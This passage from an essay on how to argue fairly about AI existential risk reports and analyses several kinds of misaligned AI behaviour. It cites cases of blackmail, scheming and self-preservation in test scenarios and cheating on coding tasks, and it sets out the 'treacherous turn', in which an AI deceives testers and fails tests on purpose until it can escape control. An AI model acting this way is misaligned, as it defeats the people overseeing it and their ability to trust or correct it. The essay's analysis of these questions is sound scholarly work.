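3. At any checkpoint they reach, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
4. So people can prevent superintelligent AI from destroying humanity by deciding well at these checkpoints.

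Steven Pinker gives the shortest version of the critics' argument in his advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer: "don't build one." Blake Richards and colleagues give the fullest in an essay arguing that a superintelligence would want to keep people alive because it would need them to supply its energy and computer chips.

Swoboda and colleagues find that the argument fails mainly at step 3. They argue that a superintelligence could make money on the financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and store copies of itself in many places, so the later checkpoints would offer little protection once it exists. They find the decision whether to build it a more promising checkpoint. But people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. AI models have developed abilities that their makers didn't predict, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month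 pause that an open letter asked for in 2023. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, where Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works.

Swoboda and colleagues' reply is stronger on shutdown than on resources. An AI might gain money and influence by trading shares and deceiving people, but people would still run the power stations and chip factories. The reply therefore makes a better case for loss of human control than for extinction, which is mainly what they mean by existential risk.

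The reconstruction's conclusion, that people *can* prevent the disaster, is also too weak for the critics. Most advocates agree with it, or they wouldn't bother to warn anyone. To show that the risk is low, a critic needs to add the premise that people probably *will* act in time at one of the checkpoints. The failed pause is evidence against this missing premise, not against step 4.

Swoboda and colleagues treat another argument more generously. The argument is that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as recklessness, so reducing those failings is enough and scenarios of AI takeover need little study. They object that researchers working separately could create a danger even if none of them is reckless. They then give the critic's best reply, that failing to coordinate is itself a human failing. But if every possible disaster counts as the result of human failing, the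 premise is trivially true, and people may still have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter.

They say they aim for a plausible line of thought rather than an exact account of what any critic believes. Readers therefore can't conclude that Richards and colleagues have lost the argument until someone has asked them whether they accept the premises.

### Finding where two arguments part

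*Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong (first posted in December 2025, revised in September 2026), uses language models to break down far more arguments. It covers long interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two models separately broke down what each guest said about AI's risks into conclusions and premises, and a third compared the two breakdowns and produced the final version. This produced 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them about existential risk.

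The models then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from different speakers, making 9,182 pairs. In 18% of these, the two conclusions didn't contradict each other. For the rest, the models looked for *root* disagreements, meaning those that don't depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers. If people disagreed about each type of premise as often as they used it, the two columns below would match.

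| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages, as a filter blocks spam. | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves. | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. | 38.6% | 19.0% |
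| Evaluative | Human extinction would be unacceptable. | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements in debates about AI catastrophe concern what causes what and what will happen, and the rest concern definitions. A speaker who accuses the other side of not caring about humanity has therefore usually misread the dispute. A project that brought opposing experts together for months also found that values weren't the main source of disagreement.

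The study compares Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both consider extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good systems countering bad ones, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final. They may disagree less than this suggests, because part of Yampolskiy's conclusion is that nobody can *guarantee* permanent safety, and LeCun could accept this and still call the risks manageable.

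A serious weakness of the method, as a way of stating people's views, is that nobody asked the speakers whether they held the premises. Language models had to fill in at least one premise for 76% of the conclusions across all topics. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the chains with summaries written by language models, not with the interviews. The summaries may also have hidden disagreements about definitions by clarifying vague wording. One podcast host chose all the guests, so the percentages may not hold for the wider dispute.

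### Which text to answer

Barnett and colleagues chose Yudkowsky and Soares's book because they thought it came closest to "a canonical case for AI doom". Such a case is hard to find. Another critic asked an online forum with many advocates for the best single article arguing that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 10%. The critic had considered a well-known report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, but its original estimate was only 5% by 2070. One person replied that no single article was both reasonable and up to date, and offered several partial ones. Others suggested a survey of AI risks or Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities". AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* doesn't choose a single case either, and lists counterarguments to each of its ten arguments.

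*Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* treats Yudkowsky's list as almost the perfect example of a bad argument, a string of claims with little evidence or structure. Yet its author puts the chance of doom at 2–20%, a range that overlaps with many advocates' estimates. A critic can reject a famous text completely and still think the risk is substantial.

Advocates say that critics avoid the strongest version of the case. The complaint is useful only if the advocate names that version. Critics, who have no standard text either, could make the same complaint, so one rule can serve both sides:

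1. Name the claim you want to test and the people who make it.
2. Ask them for their best text. If they don't offer one, use their latest full statement of reasons in preference to an interview or a fictional scenario.
3. Before attacking a premise, check whether anyone else who makes the claim has defended that premise better. If so, answer the better defence.
4. Say which other arguments depend on the premise, and limit your verdict to those.

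By this rule, the book was a fair choice for testing Yudkowsky and Soares's own view, because it was their latest full statement of it, but a poor choice for testing the views of everyone who worries about AI. Someone who objects to a critic's choice of text should name a better one and the premise it defends better.

How far a refutation reaches depends on what it has shown.

| What the refutation shows | Whom it affects |
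|---|---|
| A text defends one of its premises badly. | Anyone who relies on that text for the premise |
| The premise is false. | Everyone whose argument needs the premise |
| Every known argument for the claim fails. | Everyone who makes the claim, though it could still be true |
| The claim is false. | Everyone who makes the claim |

Suppose an advocate puts the risk of extinction at 20%, with 15 points from AI systems pursuing the wrong goals and 5 points from people using AI to make biological weapons. A critic who completely refutes the argument about goals can claim a major success, but can't say that the advocate has nothing left to worry about, because a risk of about 5% remains.

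### What went wrong in the Munk Debate

In June 2023, four AI researchers debated whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes later listed five ways in which the two sides had talked past each other. Byrnes firmly agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, and has put the chance of human extinction from AI within 30 years above 50%.

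Byrnes's first point is about what each side took for granted. LeCun said there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the risk so that they would solve it. Byrnes compares this to fire in a city. An outsider may say that fires rarely spread, but the fire chief thinks about little else, because they rarely spread only as long as somebody keeps stopping them. If the risk were 30% with no safety work and 1% with the usual amount, each side could be quoting a correct figure. They could settle this by saying how much safety work their estimates assume.

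Byrnes also noticed that all four speakers kept arguing about how soon dangerous AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it, though the motion mentioned neither. He says that if astronomers saw a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, everyone would call it an existential threat. On this point he criticizes his own side most, especially Bengio, who came close to conceding that the danger is worth worrying about only if such AI is less than 20 years away.

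According to Byrnes, all four speakers also chose arguments partly for how those arguments made each side look, and all four drifted from whether the threat exists to the separate question of what governments should do about it. A person can think alcoholism is a terrible problem without wanting Prohibition back, and Byrnes himself mildly opposed a recently proposed ban on training large AI models.

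In his last point, Byrnes responds to Mitchell, who said in her opening and closing statements that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms such as misinformation and bias. He says that by this logic every problem distracts from every other, and that Mitchell assumed the motion was false instead of arguing against it. If AI has more than a 10% chance of causing extinction within 50 years, it deserves attention even if other problems get less.

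Byrnes's own side shows most in this part of his list. A reader objected that attention and money are limited, so it is legitimate to demand sensible priorities, and Byrnes agreed that trade-offs exist. A fairer restatement of Mitchell's argument is that the danger is remote and speculative, so it shouldn't take attention from harms that people already suffer. Byrnes could still reject her premise, but he could no longer reply that any issue distracts from every other issue.

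## Deciding which objections must be answered

Anyone who argues about AI catastrophe in public soon faces more objections than they can answer. Johnson (2001), in *More on Arguers and Their Dialectical Obligations*, quotes an email from the philosopher John Searle, who said that if he replied to everyone who objected to his views, he would "have time for nothing else". But someone who answers only the easy objections can look thorough while avoiding the ones that matter. A judge needs a standard for how much an arguer must answer, and it must be the same for advocates and critics.

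### Johnson's second tier

The Canadian logician Ralph Johnson argued in *Manifest Rationality* (2000) that an argument is incomplete until it deals with the known objections to it. He divides an argument into an *illative core*, which consists of the premises and the conclusion they support, and a *dialectical tier*, in which, as Amy Ohler explains in a thesis on the book, the arguer anticipates and answers objections, criticisms and rival views. Johnson's reason is that people argue to persuade others rationally. A listener who knows of a strong objection can reasonably withhold her agreement until she hears a reply, however good the premises look.

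Thomas Aquinas listed the objections to his thesis, gave his own argument, and then answered each objection. Johnson would still ask whether Aquinas had picked the strongest ones. By the same standard, an essay predicting catastrophe is incomplete if it explains why machines could endanger us without hating us but doesn't address whether people would notice the danger in time.

Govier (1997), in *Arguing Forever?*, supports Johnson's basic idea with interviews by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn. Kuhn asked 160 people what causes unemployment, why children fail at school and why ex-prisoners return to crime. Half couldn't state a single objection to their own view. One said that opponents would have every possible argument and "still would not persuade me". Kuhn concludes that people who don't understand other positions don't fully understand their own.

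In *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*, Scott Aikin makes the requirement stricter by treating it as a matter of knowledge as well as persuasion. On his view, an advocate who knows of a serious unanswered objection has weaker grounds for their estimate, even if nobody in the audience has heard the objection.

### Govier's regress

Trudy Govier thinks that Johnson's requirement, as he states it, goes too far. A reply to an objection is itself an argument, so the requirement means the arguer must also answer objections to the reply. If each argument faces three objections, the arguer must give 3 replies in the first round, 9 in the second and 27 in the third. New objections also keep appearing, so a complete case may not stay complete.

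Johnson later softened the thesis. In *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* (2002), he requires a dialectical tier only of arguments "in the paradigmatic sense". A set of premises and a conclusion can therefore still count as an argument on its own, but this doesn't show how many replies are enough.

Govier's solution is to distinguish an *exhaustive case*, which deals with every objection and rival position raised so far, from a *good case*, which deals only with the significant ones. An objection is significant if it would refute the position or ruin the argument, or if the audience takes it seriously. Arguers should therefore answer an objection that worries the audience even if it seems silly to them as arguers. Govier admits she hasn't fully solved the problem. Her distinction stops the regress only if the objections become less serious as the exchange goes on, which doesn't always happen.

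Johnson limits the duty to reply in proportion to how badly an objection could damage the argument. Someone who faces more objections than they can answer should start with critiques of the whole argument, then take criticisms of particular steps, then objections that come without supporting reasons, and then rival positions. Friendly comments and requests for clarification come last. Leaving clarification until last works badly in debates about AI, because nobody can assess a prediction of "similarly bad outcomes" until someone explains which outcomes those are. Johnson also leaves open how to tell which criticisms are the most damaging.

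Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's rules of discussion normally require people to defend a claim when challenged, with two exceptions. Nobody has to defend a claim again to the same opponent if nothing has changed since the last time, or to someone who won't accept any rules or starting points. A critic who has already heard a reply to "just turn it off" should therefore say what is wrong with that reply before raising the objection again.

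Replying also takes time. *Criticism is sanctified in EA*, which is about effective altruism (a movement that has funded much AI safety research), points out that criticism stings, so answering it can feel urgent and important when it isn't. This is a good reason to rank objections before answering any, though a group that dislikes criticism could easily use it as an excuse not to answer.

### What a critic owes

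Johnson and Govier focus mainly on the duties of the person making the argument. *The burden of criticism* (van Laar and Krabbe, 2011) examines the critic's duties. It concentrates on critics who only express doubt, because a critic who asserts an opposing view has to defend it like anyone else.

A doubt is much more helpful when the critic gives a reason for it. Suppose an advocate claims that a superintelligent system would have the wrong goals. A critic who asks only "Why?" is making what van Laar and Krabbe call a *pure challenge*, which gives the advocate no idea what would count as a good answer. A *bound challenge* includes the reason for the doubt, as in "Why, when today's models mostly do what people ask?" The advocate can then answer by showing either that today's models are less obedient than they seem or that their obedience is weak evidence about a superintelligent system.

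An advocate who receives a vague objection can ask for more, within limits.

| What the arguer asks the critic | When the question is fair | Whether the critic must answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Why do you doubt this?" | Always | Only if the claim was a presumption |
| "Why do you think it's false?" | Only if the critic has said it is false | Yes |
| "What entitles you to question it?" | Only if the claim was a presumption | Yes |

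A presumption here is something both parties have accepted as a starting point, or that people in their field normally take for granted. Suppose a critic and an advocate agree to assume that AI will keep improving, and the critic withdraws that assumption halfway through. The critic then owes an explanation, because the advocate planned the argument around the assumption. Van Laar and Krabbe call a refusal to explain the *Fallacy of Thwarting*. In other cases the critic may stay silent about their reasons, but Van Laar and Krabbe think it better to explain, because doing so helps both sides find where they disagree.

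A good objection is relevant to something the other side has said, specific about which step it disputes, and clear about what would answer it. "This is all speculation" meets none of these criteria. A critic could instead say, "You assume that the system could copy itself without anyone noticing, and I'd withdraw my objection if you showed how."

In a published commentary on the paper, Marcelo Dascal objects that this duty can't apply to every kind of debate. When both speakers want to win, a critic who shows the opponent how to answer works against their own goal. This is a fair point about what competitors can expect of each other. But the audience of a debate on AI usually wants to find out how dangerous it is, and a judge can mark down a debater whose objections are too vague to help.

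### When most of those who engaged were persuaded

Advocates sometimes say that most people who engage seriously with the arguments end up agreeing. The economist Philip Trammell has pointed out that this could be true even if the arguments were bad. People who find an early step implausible tend to stop there, so most of those who reach the end accept the earlier steps.

Suppose 1,000 people start a five-round course on AI catastrophe. In each round, 80% of those present accept the argument, and the rest leave.

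| Round | People who hear it | People who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 2 | 800 | 640 |
| 3 | 640 | 512 |
| 4 | 512 | 410 |
| 5 | 410 | 328 |

The organisers can truthfully report that 80% of the people who heard the last round accepted it, but only 33% of the original group accept every step. With ten rounds, 80% of the last audience would still accept the last round, but only 11% of the original group would accept every step.

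The calculation assumes that everyone who rejects a step leaves at once, everyone who accepts it stays, and nobody returns or changes their mind. It also assumes the same chance of acceptance for every person in every round. But some people leave because they are bored or busy, and some critics stay for years. Someone can also reject one step and still believe in the danger for another reason, so the 33% isn't the share who believe the conclusion.

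The filtering is stronger if some people are more receptive than others, and later arguments then seem more convincing even though they are no better. Suppose half the group have a 95% chance of accepting each step and the other half have a 65% chance. The first step is still accepted by 80% of the group, but the last is accepted by about 90% of those who remain, because most of the sceptical half have dropped out by then.

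Real audiences show some evidence of filtering. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reports that people who knew very little about AI thought the issue less important, and suggests that people study it partly because they already think it matters. The experiment also tested the arguments more directly by comparing people who were given essays on AI risk with a control group. Readers became more concerned by about 0.5 points on average, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. This suggests that the arguments persuade some people, but the change is small.

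AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll of the American public, who hadn't chosen to study the subject. Each person gave a probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and answered again. About 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. But one short argument is a weak test of a case that takes a book to set out, and the answers were very noisy. People rated a control argument, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, as the third most compelling.

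An earlier round of the poll shows why replies matter. When AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. It didn't include replies to the counterarguments, so the result may show only that people are swayed by whichever side they read last.

### What weak critics reveal

An advocate can reply that the evidence is the quality of the critics' answers, not the number of people who agree. If able people have spent decades looking for a flaw and their best objections are still poor, the argument is probably sound. For example, there are more good arguments for a round Earth than for a flat one, and we can explain this without appealing to filtering.

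The reply is that filtering also affects the quality of the objections. A neuroscientist who thinks the chance of AI catastrophe is one in a million will probably go back to neuroscience instead of spending years on a refutation. Christian apologists can answer most objections they hear because they work on the answers full time, while few sceptics make a career of opposing them. The shortage of scholarly work disputing existential risk from AI may mean that the critics' case is weak, or that the people who could have developed it lost interest. *In group "consensus" could just be selection effects* adds that filtering is more dangerous here because many of the arguments for worrying about AI are qualitative. If the consensus about them is mistaken, there is often no experiment that could correct it, as there could be for a measurement.

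The rejoinder is right that weak critics are only weak evidence for a strong case. But it doesn't show that any particular argument is wrong, and someone who has checked every step doesn't need to know how many others agree. It also becomes weaker as people keep looking for objections, because it's less likely that everyone has missed a decisive one. Advocates could test the rejoinder by paying able sceptics to study the whole case and write the best reply they can. Critics' meetings and newsletters filter their audiences too, so a critic can't cite agreement there as evidence either.

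### Demands to read or publish first

Requiring critics to finish a long reading list can make the filtering worse, because most people who read thousands of pages will be those who liked the first hundred. One forum reader, annoyed by the Idle Words talk against the case for AI catastrophe, wrote that people probably shouldn't have an opinion if they hadn't read all of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* or of the forum Less Wrong and had only the surface features of the arguments to go on.

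Critics also demand background reading. In *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*, a contributor discusses development economists whose objections to effective altruism depend on background that they share but outsiders lack. The contributor concedes that "read these eleven books" is a poor way to communicate it.

Defenders can fairly ask critics to read a text they attack, to search the literature before claiming that nobody has considered their point, or to read a particular chapter that answers their objection. Sending critics to an entire literature is unfair, because a defender who knows it can find the right page in minutes, while the critic might need months. A defender who can't summarise in a paragraph what the reading would show hasn't given the critic a reason to do it.

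Critics sometimes demand that advocates publish in academic journals before anyone listens to them, or build a formal model, as the economist Tyler Cowen has asked. A model is a fair request when the claim depends on quantities that interact. For example, if AI speeds up AI research, which then produces better AI, nobody can work out in words alone how fast progress will be. Peer review is a fair request when an advocate presents a claim as established science. Neither is fair as a condition for hearing a verbal argument, since a critic who sees a flaw in it can name the flaw. Referees who find a subject silly may also reject good papers on it, and a formal model's results depend on its assumptions. In the filtering example, 33% of the original group accept every step if everyone is equally receptive, but about 44% do if half the group has a 95% chance of accepting each step and the other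 half has a 65% chance.

A judge can test any of these demands by asking which disputed step the missing book, paper or model would help settle. If the person making the demand can name the step, the two sides can argue about it straight away.

### A triage rule

Govier's and Johnson's limits suggest a simple rule for both sides. A party owes a full reply to an objection if:

1. it would change the conclusion if it were correct;
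2. competent people hold it; and
3. nobody has met it yet.

Otherwise, the party can point to an existing reply or concede the objection.

Whether an objection would change the conclusion depends on how strong the conclusion is. Suppose an advocate claims that the risk is at least 5% and personally estimates 20%. The advocate can concede an objection that would lower the estimate to 15%, because the claim would still hold. But four objections that each cut the estimate by a third would together lower it to about 4%. A judge therefore has to consider what would follow if several minor objections were all correct.

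A critic needs to be competent on the point in dispute. An electrical engineer may know more than a famous AI researcher about whether machines could run a power grid without people. This requirement is meant to save time, but it can fail badly, because an unknown person may be the first to notice a fatal flaw. If an objection is clearly reasoned and would obviously change the conclusion, the judge should require a reply no matter who raised it.

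An arguer who points to an existing reply has to cite the passage that answers the objection. If the critic then explains why that passage fails, the objection needs a new answer. If the critic only repeats the objection, the arguer need not answer again, which limits Govier's regress. The arguer can also concede the objection, but then has to lower the estimate or narrow the claim accordingly.

### Four objections put through the rule

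Wilson often hears from friends and family the objection that earlier scares about technology came to nothing. Competent people hold this view, and it would lower many people's estimates of the risk, but advocates have published a reply, which is that the record is a good guide only if AI is the same sort of technology. An advocate can point to that reply and summarise it, since the audience clearly takes the objection seriously. The reply does have to address the objection being made. ControlAI's *Handling Common Reactions* gives campaigners an answer to the complaint that AI risk sounds like science fiction, including a prediction attributed to IBM's Thomas Watson in 1943 that the world might need five computers. Watson probably never said it, and such examples wouldn't answer Wilson's friends because they show only that people underestimate new technology, not that it is dangerous.

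Gary Marcus objects that nobody has explained how a superintelligence would kill everyone, and the best attempt he knows of didn't satisfy him. If he is right, predictions of extinction lack a step they need, so an advocate who predicts extinction should answer him in full. An advocate who predicts only a permanent loss of human control can concede much of the objection, because people could lose control without all dying. If an advocate offers Marcus the "AI 2027" scenario in reply, he should say which step fails or what further detail he needs.

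Swoboda and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could stop people from switching it off. If they are right, critics who rely on shutdown lose their main safeguard. The best existing reply is Blake Richards and colleagues' point that the system would still need people. This is a reason to expect it to keep people alive, but not to expect it to leave them in charge. A critic who denies only that AI will cause extinction can therefore use this reply, but one who also denies that people will lose control needs a further argument.

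Scott Alexander mentions that Yann LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company, and someone could use this as an objection to LeCun's reassurances. The objection fails the first condition, because LeCun's argument that good AI systems will counter bad ones is just as strong or weak no matter who pays him. He can concede the fact in a sentence and doesn't need to reply further.

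## Testing the charge that a position is unfalsifiable

A critic who can show that a claim is untestable may feel no need to answer the argument for it. Barnett and colleagues make this charge in the title of their essay against Yudkowsky and Soares, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Matthew Barnett had already raised it in a comment on the communications strategy that MIRI (2024) published in May. He complained that MIRI's researchers rarely predict anything new about the time before the catastrophe, which makes their theories appear unfalsifiable. But people use "unfalsifiable" for at least four different complaints, and one can apply to a claim without the others applying.

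### Four complaints under one name

| Complaint | Example | What follows if it is justified |
|---|---|---|
| No observation could ever count against the claim. | "AI might kill everyone one day." | The claim rules nothing out, so it is no guide to what will happen. |
| No observation could count against it before the catastrophe. | "The AI will seem harmless until the day it strikes." | The claim may be true, but evidence can't help anyone decide in time. |
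| Its holders adjust it after each result. | "The AI passed the test, so it must have seen through it." | The results they adjusted it to fit give it little support. |
| Its holders predict nothing that their rivals don't also predict. | "AI will get better at mathematics." | Their correct predictions give no reason to prefer them to those rivals. |

The claim in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can be falsified. Yudkowsky and Soares would be wrong if a company built a superintelligence with present methods and people were still alive fifty years later. Barnett and colleagues object that the theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems, which makes it "functionally unfalsifiable", and that Yudkowsky and Soares only ever explain results afterwards. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. A judge therefore has to look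 for predictions about present systems, for changes to the theory, and for any predictions that rival theories didn't also make.

### Popper's criterion and its limits

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if it rules out some possible observation. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, so astronomers could have shown it to be wrong at the eclipse of 1919. Popper contrasted Einstein's theory with Alfred Adler's psychology. If one man drowned a child and another died trying to save one, Adler's followers could attribute both acts to feelings of inferiority, so neither man's behaviour could count against the theory.

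Taken literally, the falsifiability criterion excludes too much. "There is a black swan somewhere" is a sensible claim, but no number of white swans refutes it. Forecasts that give a 10% or a 1% chance of extinction by 2036 are both compatible with either outcome. The criterion also lets in too much, because an astrologer who predicts a wedding in June makes a testable claim. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2025) rejects it as a way to tell science from pseudoscience.

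Scientists can also save a theory from a bad result by changing a background assumption. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers proposed that there was an unseen planet, worked out where it should be, and found Neptune there in 1846. They later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain a similar discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but it didn't exist. Both adjustments were respectable because astronomers could test them by looking for the planets.

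Other adjustments add nothing that anyone could check. *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (Boudry and Braeckman, 2011) distinguishes two ways a belief system can escape criticism. An *immunizing strategy* is an argument that believers bring in from outside the system to protect it, such as a healer's excuse that hostile observers spoiled the test. An *epistemic defense mechanism* is part of the system itself. For instance, a theory about a powerful conspiracy implies that the conspirators will hide the evidence, so its believers can count missing evidence as support.

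Some wrongdoers hide the evidence, so the idea of an AI that behaves well until it can win isn't necessarily just a way to protect a position from refutation, even if it looks like one. An auditor who suspects a careful embezzler can reasonably go on suspecting him when the accounts look clean, as long as something other than the clean accounts made her suspicious.

Adding a detail to make a theory fit the evidence can also make the theory less probable to begin with. The philosopher Michael Huemer discusses the theory that you are a brain in a vat, receiving fake experiences. It is compatible with almost any experience, so it predicts your actual ones poorly. Someone could improve the fit by adding that the scientists running the vat chose to simulate exactly this world. To use invented figures, if the vat theory starts at 10% and the scientists could equally well have simulated any of 100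 worlds, the improved theory starts at 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.1%. It fits the evidence a hundred times better than the original but starts out a hundred times less probable, so the addition gains nothing. The same is true when an advocate adds "and the AI is hiding its goals behind exactly this kind of helpfulness", unless there was already a reason to expect that behaviour.

### Six cases that both sides claim

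Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from present systems. Barnett and colleagues found it in the book's online appendix, which lists six cases:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote worms (programs that copy themselves between computers) and left itself messages.
- Several AI models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed.
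- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look just like what their "alien drives" theory predicts, and very unlike what the theory that "it's easy to make AIs nice" predicts. Barnett and colleagues think a "human drives" theory fits every case better, because people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare.

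The two sides are comparing the alien theory with different rivals. Suppose the chance of cases like these is 10% if it is easy to make AI nice, and 60% if AI systems have either human or alien drives. The likelihood ratio is then 6 for alien drives over easy niceness, and 1 for alien drives over human ones. On these invented figures, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the cases count against the companies' optimism, and Barnett and colleagues are right that they don't show that the drives are alien.

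S.K., who replied to the essay point by point on the forum LessWrong, tries to separate the two theories with two examples. GPT-4o became obsessed with spirals, and S.K. says that two Claude models share the obsession and that nobody can easily explain it. Grok was allegedly instructed only not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and almost no ordinary person would respond to that by playing Hitler, as Grok did. These are better cases than most of the six, but they aren't decisive. AI models learn from human writing, which includes a lot about mysticism and Hitler, so even a system with very strange drives might express them in human ways. Neither side had written down beforehand which behaviours would count as alien and which as human.

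S.K. also points out that human drives wouldn't make AI safe. If AI systems are like people, keeping them harmless may be as hard as it would have been to keep the Germans from supporting the Nazis. So a critic who wins the argument that AI drives won't be alien still has to show that powerful systems with human drives would be safe.

Barnett and colleagues make another objection that is hard to reconcile with their title's charge that the theory is unfalsifiable. They write that millions of people use AI every day, yet "we rarely, if ever, catch such AIs plotting to kill everyone", although the theory would most naturally predict that we would. If the theory does predict this, it is testable, and the evidence so far counts against it. S.K. replies that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying. Barnett and colleagues could answer that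 the theory fails on its natural reading and is untestable on the reading its defenders prefer. That is a fair argument, but they would have to make it about a particular reading, and S.K.'s reading does predict that attempts will become more common as systems become able to succeed.

### Adjusted theories and borrowed predictions

According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or predict that AI with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly, but have since insisted that their theories always allowed for both. Some years earlier, critics made a similar complaint: they had read Yudkowsky's early essays as implying that an AI would struggle to understand what people want, yet language models understand this quite well. MIRI's side replied that it had always expected a superintelligence to understand people, and that the difficulty was getting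 it to care about what they want.

A judge can check whether the position was adjusted by reading the early texts and checking their dates. If they already separate understanding what people want from caring about it, the position wasn't adjusted. If they don't, the adjustment may still be a good one, provided it leads to a new prediction, as proposing the existence of Neptune did. One such prediction is that a model will sometimes explain correctly what its user wants and then knowingly do something else.

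Yudkowsky has changed his mind about some things. In the comments under Barnett and colleagues' essay, he says he has sharply changed MIRI's public mission twice. In 2001 he realised that making an AI's goals safe might be a problem, and in the early 2020s he concluded that the technical work wouldn't be finished in time. Both changes made him more worried, so they don't show what would make him less worried.

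Testing the complaint about distinctive predictions requires searching other people's work. Duncan Sabien of MIRI counts emergent drives, deception, hacking and brittle proxies among the predictions that he says have come true. A *brittle proxy* is a target that stands in for what people want but stops matching it under pressure. But another commenter under the Mechanize essay traces one well-known failure of this kind back to before MIRI existed. In a 1998 paper, researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. In 2004, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track shuffled back and forth along one straight stretch.

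Anyone who knew this work could have expected AI to exploit badly designed rewards. MIRI can still claim to have predicted better than people who thought such failures would disappear as AI improved, but not better than Barnett and colleagues, who also expect cheating and flattery and consider them among the most plausible future risks.

### An AI that behaves well until it can win

Barnett and colleagues describe Yudkowsky and Soares's methods as "more theology than science". A decade earlier, the legal scholar John Danaher had made a much more specific comparison with theology in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). He was sympathetic to the case for AI risk and wanted to strengthen it.

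Sceptical theists respond to the argument that a good, all-powerful God wouldn't allow pointless suffering. Suppose a deer suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Proponents of the argument reason that its suffering seems pointless, so it probably is, which is evidence that there is no God. Sceptical theists reject the inference from "seems pointless" to "probably is pointless". They say people understand so little of reality and morality that God may have reasons nobody can imagine.

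Danaher finds the same move in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Some critics propose testing a new AI many times in a sealed environment and releasing it only if it always behaves well. Bostrom answers that a clever AI with hostile goals would behave well in order to get out, and would reveal those goals only when nobody could stop it. He calls this the *treacherous turn*. The AI might even fail difficult tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become. Testers therefore can't conclude from an AI's good behavior that it is safe.

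Opponents of sceptical theism say it would leave believers unable to act. They argue that a believer who finds a dying child tied to a tree should hesitate to call an ambulance, because the suffering might serve some greater good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn creates a similar problem, though only for people's dealings with AI. If an AI can completely hide its intelligence, a dangerous one could already exist. Writing in 2015, he suggested that Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing Watson might be waiting for the right moment to act.

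Danaher sees two responses. One is to call the conclusion absurd and abandon or revise the idea of the treacherous turn, just as people sensibly get on with their lives even though, as Hume pointed out, past sunrises can't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. The other is to accept the conclusion and shut down all AI research immediately, which is further than Bostrom goes. Danaher gives one reason to take the second response more seriously for AI than for God. If God made the world, everything in it is some evidence of his intentions, whereas testers see an AI only in an artificial box. He concludes that people arguing about superintelligence need to settle which mere possibilities deserve attention.

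The possibility of deception weakens good behaviour as evidence of safety, but it doesn't make that evidence almost worthless, as people who fully accept the treacherous turn have to believe. Testers can also look for the moment Bostrom calls the "conception of deception", when an AI first realises that it ought to deceive people. He thinks it might then cover its tracks quickly. But if the ability to deceive develops gradually, some systems should try it before they are good at it and get caught. If companies had built more and more capable systems and never caught one deceiving anybody, that would have counted against Bostrom. Claude Opus 4's scheming is the kind of result he should expect.

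### Cookies and Ponzi schemes

Barnett and colleagues ridicule suspicion of well-behaved AI with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker may be generous or planning to poison everyone. Perhaps most conceivable motives for sharing cookies aren't generous, but it would be silly to suspect murder without specific evidence.

Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), tells a story with the opposite moral. A spokesman for Bernie Bankman's investment scheme boasts that its investors have always got back 144% of their money after two years. He dismisses any doubt as an elaborate theory about motives that nobody can observe. His opponent answers that nobody has observed Bankman's honesty either, since a swindler who wanted to attract more money would pay people back just as an honest investor would.

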